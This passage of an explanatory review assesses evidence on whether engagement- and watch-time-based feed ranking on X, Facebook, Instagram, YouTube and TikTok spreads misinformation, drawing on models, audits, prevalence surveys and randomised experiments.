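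Germano and colleagues also assume that the truth lies near the middle of opinion, which makes an extreme item false almost by definition. Their model as it stands doesn't apply where most people are wrong about something, and they acknowledge that large asymmetries may change the results.

The two economic models also give different results for personalised feeds. Germano and colleagues find that personalisation increases polarisation but barely affects misinformation, because it mainly replaces one group's clicks on distant items with the other group's clicks on the same items. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, like-minded networks do spread misinformation, because people in them are less afraid of being called out.

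D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested some of this on people. They first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of news articles about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. People on the extreme left said they would like or share about 50% of the articles they clicked on, and people on the extreme right about 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

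This is the pattern that Germano and colleagues assume, but much weaker. Their formula assumes that people exactly in the centre never like or share anything and, in its simplest version, that 86% of people two standard deviations away are willing to. The measured behaviour lies between that assumption and the one that reverses the result, in which people are equally likely to like or share whatever their views. In simulations based on the measured rates, giving likes and shares more weight still moved clicks towards the extremes, though many of the participants already held strong views.

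In the second experiment, 1,534 people saw rankings that changed after every response. One ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other was separate for each political group and gave 1 point for a click and another 100 for a like or share. With the second, left- and right-leaning people clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and 15–20% less on centrist ones, than with the first. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 in the shared ranking, but 3.9 in the left's ranking and 5.5 in the right's.

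The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares together, so it can't separate their effects. In the simulations, personalisation had the larger effect. Each topic had only three independent rankings per system, too few for a significance test that treats each ranking as one observation. D'Ignazi and colleagues recorded the political leaning of each article's source, not whether the article was true.

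None of these models includes viewing time. To extend Germano and colleagues' argument to a dwell score, we would need to know whether people with extreme views also look longer at extreme items, not just whether they share them.

### When likes can stand in for replies

Li and Gao look for the cause in how X adds its predictions together. They class likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as considered ones, because these involve reading a post and writing something. In a weighted sum, enough predicted quick reactions can make up for a lack of considered ones. With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, a rise of 27 percentage points in the predicted probability of a like offsets a fall of one percentage point in that of a reply.

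They call this property "engagement fungibility". A scoring rule $\Phi$ has it if the exchange rate between any quick reaction $j$ and any considered reaction $i$,

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\partial\Phi/\partial p_j}{\partial\Phi/\partial p_i}$$

is positive and stays the same whatever the predictions are. A post with no predicted replies then gets as much credit for an extra like as a post with many.

Li and Gao prove that every rule with this property orders posts exactly as some weighted sum would. This can be seen on a graph of the chance of a like against the chance of a reply, where points with the same score form a curve. If the exchange rate never changes, these curves are straight, parallel lines, as they are for a weighted sum. Changing the weights changes only the slope of the lines, so a platform that wants to stop likes from substituting for replies needs a different kind of rule.

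The theorem doesn't show that this substitution helps misinformation. Li and Gao looked for evidence of this in 40.3 million posts about the 2024 American election, collected from X between May and November that year. They rated each post's credibility by the sites it linked to, then compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts with the same total engagement. On average, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on the low-credibility posts and 46.4% on the high-credibility ones.

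Those percentages leave out likes, the most common quick reaction. With likes included, the average counts imply that replies made up about 12% of all engagement on low-credibility posts and 15% on high-credibility ones. The difference is in the same direction, but only about four percentage points.

### The simulation and the proposed threshold

Earlier simulations compared whole recommender systems, so they couldn't show which part of a system matters. Li and Gao rebuilt a small version of X's 2023 ranking model and changed only the scoring rule. Their model predicts four actions for each post, combines the predictions into a score, and gives the post exposure in proportion to that score. The simulation then draws the number of responses at random, with settings chosen to match the reply counts in the election data.

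The rule that worked best multiplies the usual weighted sum by a gate:

$$S=S_{\text{sum}}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_{\text{slow}}-\theta)/s}}$$

Here $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the sum that comes from replies and quotes, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $s$ sets how gradually the gate opens. With $\theta=1$ and $s=0.5$, a post with a sum of 2 scores 1.46 if replies and quotes supply 1.5 of the 2 points, because the gate is 73% open. If they supply only 0.5, the gate is 27% open and the post scores 0.54.

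With a threshold of 2, low-credibility posts' share of exposure fell by about 8% in relative terms, which works out to a drop from roughly 44% to 40% in the simulated mix. High-credibility posts gained that share. Expected engagement per showing rose, so on these figures the company would not lose activity.

Li and Gao also tried 2,083 sets of weights without a gate. In 74.3% of them the "credibility gap" widened. The term is confusing, because they define the gap as low-credibility exposure minus high-credibility exposure, and low-credibility posts were already behind. A wider gap in their sense means that low-credibility posts caught up, and a narrower one means that they fell further behind. Some sets of weights did push them back, but by less than a gate with a threshold of 1:

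| Weights | Effect, as a share of the gate's |
|---|---|
| Count only replies and quotes | 6.9% |
| Best set that closely preserves X's order | 24.3% |
| Count only quotes | 74.6% |

X's August 2026 weights made no significant difference in the simulation.

### How well the mechanism holds up

In Li and Gao's data, X showed low-credibility posts about a third as often as high-credibility posts on average, although the paper's title asks why misinformation propagates faster. The mechanism can at most explain why X showed low-credibility posts more often than it would have under a stricter rule.

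Quick reactions also contribute little to the scores. With the 2023 weights and the average predictions for the matched posts, likes and reposts add about 0.57 points to a low-credibility post's score and 0.54 to a high-credibility post's, out of average totals of 3.9 and 4.4 respectively. Relative to high-credibility posts, low-credibility posts therefore gain about 0.03 points from quick reactions but lose many times more because the model predicts fewer replies.

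Ignoring likes and reposts altogether achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect, but it should have achieved most of it if substitution were the main problem. The gate must therefore be doing something else as well. It probably exaggerates existing differences between posts, because it multiplies each score by a number that depends on predicted replies. Having few predicted replies already lowers a post's sum, and the gate then lowers its score further.

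A control test supports this reading. Li and Gao built a second gate that required quick reactions instead of considered ones, and by their figures it still had about two thirds of the first gate's effect. They emphasise that the two gates demoted opposite kinds of posts. This shows that the mix of reactions affects which posts fall, but not that it accounts for most of the change in exposure.

The simulated feed also lacks the personalisation of X's feed, because the rebuilt model uses 18 facts about the post, its author and the time, but none about the viewer. With the gate added, the highest-scoring tenth of posts stayed the same, and most of the movement was in the middle of the ranking, which fewer people reach. The direction of the results held in all 46 variations that Li and Gao tried, but every variation used the same basic simulation.

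Only 2.2% of the posts carried a credibility label. When Li and Gao mixed labelled and unlabelled posts, the unlabelled ones rose slightly on average under the gate. The unlabelled posts would include any false claims written as plain text.

Replies are also a doubtful sign of considered engagement, because people often reply to posts that anger them. In the earlier three-post example, the accurate report gets 0.03 points from replies and quotes, while the false claim that provokes argument gets 0.17. A threshold of 0.05 would hold back the accurate report and let the false claim through.

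Li and Gao don't cover dwell time, though the theorem's logic extends to it. X now adds points for each expected second of dwell time, so seconds can substitute for replies at a fixed rate, just as likes can. It isn't clear which side of the gate dwell time should go on, because people can spend a long time on a post either by reading a long thread, which takes effort, or by staring at a crash, which doesn't.

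In the most damaging test, which Li and Gao ran themselves, a language model rated the claims in 400 labelled posts, and the gate did not demote the misleading ones any more than the rest. They then looked at 851 posts with Community Notes, which are fact-checks written by X users. Nearly all of the notes rated the post as misleading. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the gate would demote them slightly less.

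Adding a text classifier with a small weight moved misleading posts down and kept most of the gate's original effect, but Li and Gao trained the classifier on only 400 examples. They describe the gate as a way to reduce an advantage of low-credibility sources, not as a detector of misinformation.

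## What do audits find in feeds ranked by engagement and by viewing time?

Audits record what live feeds show with the platform's real weights, demotions and users, while models and simulations show how a scoring rule could favour misinformation. Twitter, now X, is the most useful platform for studying a feed ranked mainly by actions, because it also has a chronological feed for comparison. YouTube and TikTok rely more on viewing time, but a chronological feed of followed accounts is a poor baseline for them because much of what they show comes from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

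Only some of these audits measured misinformation. Others measured anger, political slant or conflict with users' values, so their results are not evidence about false content.

### Rumours and unreliable links on Twitter

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, audited Twitter in November 2022, around the US midterm elections and just after Elon Musk bought the company. They set up 20 automated accounts, each of which first followed one candidate in a close Senate race. Twice a day, each account followed six more people, taken either from the retweets of people it already followed or from Twitter's suggestions. Twitter restricted two of the accounts. Of the other 18, five ended up following mostly left-leaning people, five mostly right-leaning people and eight a mixture.

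From 2 to 25 November, the software logged in to each account twice a day and saved the first 50 tweets from both the ranked feed and the chronological one. This produced about 90,000 tweets, which the researchers checked for misinformation. They looked for tweets about any of 135 false, misleading or unsupported election rumours, such as the claim that using a Sharpie pen invalidates a ballot. They also looked for links to sites on a published list of unreliable sources.

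For the right-leaning accounts, 28% of sessions with the ranked feed (68 of 240) contained at least one rumour, compared with 14% (34 of 240) with the chronological feed. The ranked feed also had a higher rate for the mixed accounts (6% against 2.6%) and a lower rate for the left-leaning ones (0.4% against 2.5%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The political leaning of the people an account followed mattered more than the ranking did. Right-leaning accounts got more rumours in their chronological feeds than the other accounts got in either feed.

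Links to unreliable sites followed a different pattern:

| Accounts followed | Feed | All links | Unreliable links | As a share of links | As a share of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-leaning | Chronological | 2,412 | 89 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Mostly left-leaning | Ranked | 157 | 14 | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Mixed | Chronological | 4,708 | 496 | 11.0% | 2.5% |
| Mixed | Ranked | 1,237 | 250 | 20.0% | 1.3% |
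| Mostly right-leaning | Chronological | 2,394 | 708 | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Mostly right-leaning | Ranked | 270 | 84 | 29.3% | 0.7% |

The ranked feed had far fewer unreliable links for every group because it had far fewer links overall. The share of links that were unreliable roughly doubled for the left-leaning and mixed accounts and barely changed for the right-leaning ones. Twitter's ranking therefore appears to reduce misinformation if researchers count unreliable links per tweet, but often appears to increase it if they count them per link.

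Someone scrolling through 50 tweets sees fewer unreliable links in the ranked feed, so the share of tweets is the better measure of exposure. The share of links is a better guide to whether the ranking promotes unreliable sites over reliable ones, though for the left-leaning accounts it depends on just 14 unreliable links.

The rumour result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on links. But the rumour labels show only that a tweet concerned a false or unsupported story, so a tweet correcting the story could count too. The automated accounts also never liked, replied to or shared anything, partly because Duskin and colleagues wanted to avoid promoting misleading posts during an election. The audit therefore measured what Twitter showed people based on whom they followed, before any feedback from their own engagement.

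Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, studied real users a year later. In late 2023, 243 people installed a browser extension that recorded the tweets they loaded on a computer. After a week of normal use, each person spent one week with only the ranked feed and one with only the chronological feed, in random order. News links appeared in 3.26% of tweets in the chronological feed and 0.94% in the ranked one, a drop of about 71%. Participants loaded about 700 more tweets during the ranked week but saw about 30 fewer with news links.

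The news sources in the ranked feed were less politically extreme and less closely matched to the user's own politics. The paper's abstract describes them as "slightly more reliable", but the difference was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the ranked feed showed much less news and that this news was about as reliable.

An earlier audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), which Wang and colleagues summarise, also found fewer links in Twitter's ranked feed, with a slight preference for low-quality news sources. The reduction in links is the most consistent result across these audits. Twitter may have penalised links directly, or its models may have predicted little engagement for them. If Twitter did penalise links, the fall in exposure to unreliable sites is not evidence about the effect of rewarding likes and replies.

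### View counts for low-credibility posts

In January 2023, Twitter briefly let researchers collect how many times each tweet had been seen. Corsi (2023) used these counts in *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* to study about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from a two-week period. About 88,000 linked to low-credibility sites and 188,000 to high-credibility ones.

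Well-known accounts get more views whatever they post, so Corsi sorted the tweets into 16 groups by follower count and engagement, with four bands of each. He then drew 1,000 random samples, balanced across these groups, and compared average views. Tweets with low-credibility links got 19% more views in the COVID-19 data and 96% more in the climate data.

Most of the difference came from tweets in the top band for both followers and engagement. In that group, low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 got 30% more views, and those about climate change got 129% more. Low-credibility tweets also had a much larger advantage among accounts with the old blue tick, which Twitter gave to prominent users before it began selling verification.

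The COVID-19 result is less certain than the average suggests. Low-credibility tweets came out ahead in 84% of the samples, compared with 98% for climate change.

A more serious problem is that engagement partly results from views. Suppose two tweets each have 100 likes. If 1% of viewers liked the first and 0.5% liked the second, the first had 10,000 views and the second 20,000. Matching tweets by engagement would make the second look amplified, when it was less appealing to the people who saw it. Some of the extra views of low-credibility tweets could therefore reflect a lower rate of engagement, which should move a tweet down in a feed ranked by engagement.

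Corsi also used reliable tweets as the baseline, not a chronological feed. His view counts covered every part of Twitter, including the chronological feed, so they can't show how much of the advantage came from ranking. Later view counts from X also conflict. Mosleh and colleagues found a slight advantage for low-quality sites, while Li and Gao found a strong advantage for high-credibility posts. Together, the view counts don't show a consistent advantage for misinformation on the platform.

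### Anger and hostility

Evidence that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts is stronger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed together in random order.

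Each person judged tweets from both their ranked and chronological feeds, so differences between people's tastes can't explain the results. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The share expressing hostility towards the other political side was also higher in the ranked feed, at 46% compared with 38%. Reading the ranked tweets made people feel slightly worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

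Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets as only slightly more welcome than those in the chronological feed, and they rated the ranked political tweets as less welcome. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that engagement can be a poor guide to what people want.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The ten highest-rated tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ten from Twitter's ranked feed, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Because there were so few tweets to re-rank, the results give a limited idea of what a platform could do if it ranked by stated preferences.

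Nobody in the study judged whether the tweets were true, so the audit doesn't show whether the ranking changed the share of false posts. McLoughlin and colleagues found a link between outrage and misinformation sources, so a ranking that favours anger could also favour misinformation. But a feed could also become much angrier while its share of false posts stayed the same.

### Politics and values on X in 2024

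*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* used 120 test accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, a period that included the US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed Republican politicians and right-leaning media, 30 followed their left-leaning counterparts, 30 followed a balanced set and 30 followed nobody. None of the accounts liked or replied to posts. Software collected their "For You" feeds four times a day, gathering 9.8 million tweets, and the paper analysed the posts from accounts that the test accounts did not follow.

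These posts from strangers made up more than half of the feed for accounts that followed someone. Partisan accounts saw more commentators from their own side and fewer from the other side than the balanced accounts did. The most amplified commentators on each side gained more than 50% in exposure, even though each partisan account followed only a few media outlets and politicians.

For accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning people and outlets made up 30% of exposure among the 20 accounts X recommended most, compared with 13% for left-leaning ones. The gap might reflect a preference in the ranking or a larger supply of popular right-leaning posts on X. The audit had no baseline for the accounts that followed nobody, so it could not separate these explanations.

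The exposure figures are also estimates. The researchers assumed that the top fifth of a feed gets 70% of a viewer's attention, based on studies of how views are distributed among TikTok and YouTube videos. They did not rate posts for accuracy, so the audit shows whose posts X promoted during an election but not how much misinformation it promoted.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared users' feeds with what those users said they cared about. According to 404 Media, the researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

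Participants filled in a standard survey that measures 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition and pleasure. The researchers then scored posts on the values they expressed. The accounts that participants followed mostly posted in line with the participants' values, but X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them.

Replies seem to be the main reason. They made up only 6.8% of participants' interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and X's ranking gave a reply far more weight than a like. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's summary of the study, makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But according to the researchers' own article, which Stuff republished, people engaged with plenty of posts they agreed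 with, mostly by liking them, and the conflict with their values appeared when they replied.

The posts that X amplified conflicted with Democrats' values more than four times as much as with Republicans'. In their article, the researchers attribute this to Democrats replying more often to posts they object to. Epstein was more cautious when he spoke to 404 Media, suggesting that X might also have more right-wing content.

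The study was observational, so it can't prove that reply weights caused the conflict, though that explanation fits X's published weights. X has since cut the usual weight of a reply and added the bonus for replies to friends, so the effect may be smaller now.

Conflict with a user's values is an even weaker sign of misinformation than anger is. The ranking was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others or protecting nature. Posts on any of these themes can be accurate or false, so a reader's values may clash with a correct report on crime and match a false story about an environmental disaster. The study does support the idea that a feed rewarding replies shows people more of what they argue with. This mechanism would benefit false posts only if people argue with them more than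 with other posts.

### Test accounts and counterfactual bots on YouTube

Researchers auditing YouTube have usually tested whether its recommendations lead people towards extreme videos. They train a test account by having it watch videos of a particular kind, then record what YouTube recommends. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* summarises work by Haroon and colleagues (2023), who trained accounts to represent five political positions from left to right and found that YouTube consistently recommended videos that matched each account's politics.

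Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used counterfactual bots. Two bots first replay the same real person's viewing history. One then continues replaying what the person watched, while the other follows YouTube's recommendations. The researchers compared the two to estimate how the recommendations differ from the person's own choices. By this measure, YouTube tended to move partisan users towards centrist videos.

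Both results can be true because the baselines differ. Suppose partisan videos make up 10% of YouTube's recommendations to a moderate viewer and 40% of those to a committed partisan, who would choose them 60% of the time. YouTube then tailors its recommendations to the partisan's politics but still offers a more moderate selection than the partisan would pick. Other studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which also suggests that users' own choices matter a great deal.

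A video's political leaning doesn't show whether it is true, but some audits did look at misinformation directly. Wang and colleagues report that YouTube recommended more misinformation videos to accounts that had watched them. Because such tests use accounts that have already watched several false videos, they don't show how often YouTube recommends a first one to someone who wasn't looking for it.

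These results are also hard to attribute to viewing time. When a test account watches a video, YouTube records both a click and a long viewing time, and its ranking also uses surveys, likes and other signals. A system that rewarded only clicks could respond to the same viewing history in much the same way. New audits have become harder to run, too. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), many YouTube audits relied on data access that the company no longer provides.

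### Watch time on TikTok

Viewing time is easier to separate from other behaviour on TikTok, because videos play automatically and a test account can watch one for longer without pressing anything. Researchers can start several new accounts, have some watch videos on a chosen subject for longer and the others scroll past them, then compare the feeds.

The *Wall Street Journal* audited TikTok in 2021 with automated accounts that showed their assigned interests only by how long they stayed on each video. An account that lingered on sad videos soon had a feed full of them. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* also used accounts with assigned interests and found that TikTok strongly increased the share of matching videos, usually within the first 200.

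These tests show that TikTok's feed adapts quickly to what people watch. But a video's subject doesn't indicate its accuracy, so someone who lingers on health videos might get good advice, bad advice or both. To test for misinformation, researchers would need to compare an account that lingers on false health videos with one that lingers equally long on accurate ones. If false videos increased faster in the first account's feed than accurate ones did in the second's, TikTok would be promoting false videos more than the viewer's interest in health would explain.

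Even that test would show only how TikTok uses watch time as evidence, not what it is trying to increase. A platform can use long watch time to predict that someone will press "like", then rank entirely by predicted likes. Changing how long an account watches changes the system's input but not its ranking objective.

### How common misinformation is on six platforms

Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, leads the most direct comparison of misinformation across platforms, covering France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. For its *SIMODS Report 1* (2025), researchers sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, giving posts with more views a greater chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers assessed them. The report's percentages therefore estimate how much of what people saw was misinformation.

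The second round took place in October 2025, and Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) gives the results:

| Platform | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% | about 25% |
| Facebook | about 13% | about 15% |
| YouTube | about 8% | about 12% |
| X | about 11% | about 11% |
| Instagram | about 8% | about 8% |
| LinkedIn | about 2% | about 1% |

With about 2,000 posts per platform, chance alone could move TikTok's latest figure by about two percentage points in either direction, which is much less than the gap between TikTok and the other platforms. The choice of search terms and the fact-checkers' judgements add uncertainty, so a difference of one or two points, such as the one between YouTube and X, is weak evidence that the platforms differ.

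TikTok's 25% is the share of misinformation among posts on subjects of public interest, not among everything people watch there. The sample in Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers only those posts, so it leaves out dance clips and recipes. This can change how platforms compare. If subjects of public interest made up 10% of viewing on TikTok and 30% on X, misinformation on them would account for 2.5% of all viewing on TikTok and 3.3% on X. The 10% and 30% are invented, but without the real shares we can't tell which platform shows its average user more misinformation overall.

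AI-generated content accounts for some of TikTok's misinformation figure, but TikTok would still rank highest without it. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that 24% of the misinformation posts on TikTok contained AI-generated material, compared with 19% on YouTube and 7% on Facebook. Without those posts, misinformation would still make up about 19% of TikTok's original sample and 14% of Facebook's. More than half of the AI-generated misinformation on both TikTok and YouTube was about health, and some of it used fake doctors or imitations of real ones. Only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label.

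### Why platform differences don't isolate the objective

The differences in the table do not follow the platforms' ranking objectives. TikTok, which is known for watch time, has the most misinformation, but LinkedIn has the least, and its ranking explicitly rewards long dwell. YouTube relies heavily on viewing time, but its figure is about half of TikTok's and close to that of X, whose formula mostly rewards actions. Facebook's figure is nearly twice Instagram's, although Meta owns both and ranks both using a mixture of predicted actions and viewing time.

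The platforms also differ in what people post on them. LinkedIn members usually post under their real names, where employers and colleagues can see them, so they have a reason to be careful that anonymous users of X don't have. A short video can make a false claim in a few seconds with no link or source. Someone who wants to sell a fake cure may choose TikTok because its audience is large and its videos are cheap to make. Any of these differences could affect how much misinformation is posted, before ranking has any effect.

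Feeds also differ in ways other than the signals they reward. Tech Policy Press' *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them* compares Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube on design features including how strongly they favour recent posts, where their candidate posts come from and what data they use for ranking. A feed that favours new posts may show a false claim before anyone has checked it. One that draws mainly on strangers' posts can give a false video a large audience even if its creator has no followers. Platforms also moderate differently, and one that removes false posts quickly will have fewer of them whatever its ranking formula.

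The samples may not be fully comparable either. For the first measurement, Science Feedback asked platforms for random samples of posts, but only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok granted data access too late for the researchers to use it. Some of LinkedIn's advantage in that round could therefore come from how researchers obtained its posts, though the gap with TikTok is so large that it probably has other causes too.

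Most importantly, these figures measure how common misinformation is, not how much the ranking amplified it. A feed would show about 25% misinformation if a quarter of the public-interest videos uploaded to TikTok were false and it picked among them at random. It would also show 25% if only 5% were false but TikTok's system showed them at five times their share of uploads. The two cases would look identical in Science Feedback's data, and even in the second, the extra exposure might come from watch time, likes, shares or weak moderation.

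## What do randomised experiments on real users show?

Science Feedback's figures can't separate the effect of a platform's ranking from the effect of what people upload, but a randomised experiment can. Researchers randomly split one platform's users into two groups and change the ranking for only one. Both groups draw on the same supply of posts, so if the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the change in ranking caused the difference.

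Researchers have tested changes to feed ranking in randomised experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, lasting from ten days to six months. The changes usually had large effects on what people saw but small or undetectable effects on what they thought.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment

In the largest test of whether feed ranking spreads misinformation, people saw more of it when ranking was switched off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran the experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election, from 24 September to 23 December, and describe it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). A random group of consenting users got a chronological feed, and a control group kept the usual ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential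 Election* (2023).

This is the experiment behind the 70% rise in untrustworthy content that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* gives fuller figures:

| Content | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% |
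| Political posts, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| Political posts, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| Uncivil posts, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% |

A source counted as untrustworthy if Meta had recorded at least two strikes against it for posting misinformation. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised these sources' share of posts from 2.6% to about 4.4%.

The ranked feed contained less content from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content. A score that rewards comments, combined with demotions for sources that fail fact-checks, could produce this pattern, though the experiment can't separate their effects.

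People also used the platforms less without ranking. On average, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than a typical American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is a drop of about a fifth. If both groups scrolled at the same speed on Facebook, the chronological feed raised the number of posts people saw from untrustworthy sources by about a third rather than two thirds. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Some of them may have seen more misinformation there, which the experiment did not measure.

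After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their political knowledge, their views on issues or their dislike of the other party. Three months may be too short to change these. The treatment was also incomplete, because participants' friends still had ranked feeds and passed on posts they saw there.

### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook's ranked feed changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The 2023 paper didn't report these measures. For part of the study, the control group's feed therefore contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

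Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links to estimate how much the temporary measures reduced unreliable news in the ranked feed. They used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to sort more than a thousand outlets by reliability, then tracked the unreliable outlets' share of all news views. This share fell by about 24% in the period from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. They conclude that the temporary measures may account for a considerable part of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds.

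The emergency measures probably don't account for the whole difference between the feeds. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was about 41% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole three months and had no effect on the chronological feed, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 0.59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78% of the chronological feed's. Switching to a chronological feed would then have raised exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 28% instead of 69%. Since the drop began almost halfway through the experiment, the true figure is probably between 28% and 69%.

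The 24% figure is uncertain. It comes from comparing periods before and after an election, when the news was changing for other reasons, and it is based on a different definition of untrustworthy sources. Meta has never published the exact timing of most of the measures, and a surge in false claims about voter fraud could have hidden part of their effect.

In the original paper, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that results might differ "if a different content ranking system were used" as the alternative to Facebook's normal ranking. This caveat answers only part of the criticism, because it is about the alternative feed, and Bagchi and colleagues object that the normal ranking had changed. The random assignment is still sound, so the result fairly describes Facebook's feed in late 2020, but it is a poor guide to Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month and a worse guide to its ranking now.

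### Hiding reshares and like-minded sources

A second experiment from the same project bears more directly on engagement because it removed reshared posts, which reach people when other users choose to share them. A random group of Facebook users saw no reshares for three months. The Annenberg School reports that content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6% and political news by more than half. Reshares were therefore an important route for misinformation and an even more important one for news in general.

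People who saw no reshares knew less about current events by the end of the experiment. Guess's explanation, quoted by Princeton SPIA, is that reshares leave people better informed on balance because more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Iyer reports that hiding reshares had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought various factual claims were. It also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

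*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested a third change in a study of 23,377 Facebook users. It lowered the ranking of posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared a participant's politics. Exposure to these sources fell by about a third, and participants also saw less misinformation and incivility. Again, attitudes and belief in false claims did not measurably change.

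All three experiments ran over the same months, so the emergency measures affected each control group. Their participants had also used Facebook's ranked feed for years beforehand.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Switching a ranking off may not undo what it did while it was on. Researchers could test this on X in 2023 because users could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did so, without X's involvement, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they already used. About 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks that summer.

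In all, 4,965 people finished the experiment. Some had switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one, some had switched the other way, and the rest had kept the feed they already had. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed most or all of the time.

Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, whichever one they were using:

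| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Average comments per post | 145 | 722 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Twitter's published formula from that year mainly rewarded user actions, and posts in the ranked feed had about five times as many likes and comments. The ranked feed also increased conservative content more than liberal content. News organisations' share of the feed fell by over half, and liberal and conservative outlets lost about the same proportion. This agrees with the audits in which Twitter's ranked feed contained far fewer news links.

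Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed changed some opinions. On an index of views about policy and current events, people who switched were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. The switch didn't change which party they supported or how they felt about the other party.

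Switching the ranking off had almost no effect on the same index. People who left the ranked feed differed from those who stayed by 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those the researchers moved to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists. The chronological feeds of the people who switched, which they were no longer using, had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the ranking off at that point would have kept seeing those posts.

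This complicates the Facebook result, because years of ranked suggestions may have influenced which accounts people followed. Some of the untrustworthy content in the 2020 chronological feeds could therefore have come from earlier ranking. The Facebook experiment can't show how much, because everyone in it had already used ranked feeds.

Only 1,206 participants began on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may react differently from other users, which could also explain the asymmetry. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed could also differ in ways a survey doesn't record. The changes in opinion were mostly among Republicans and independents.

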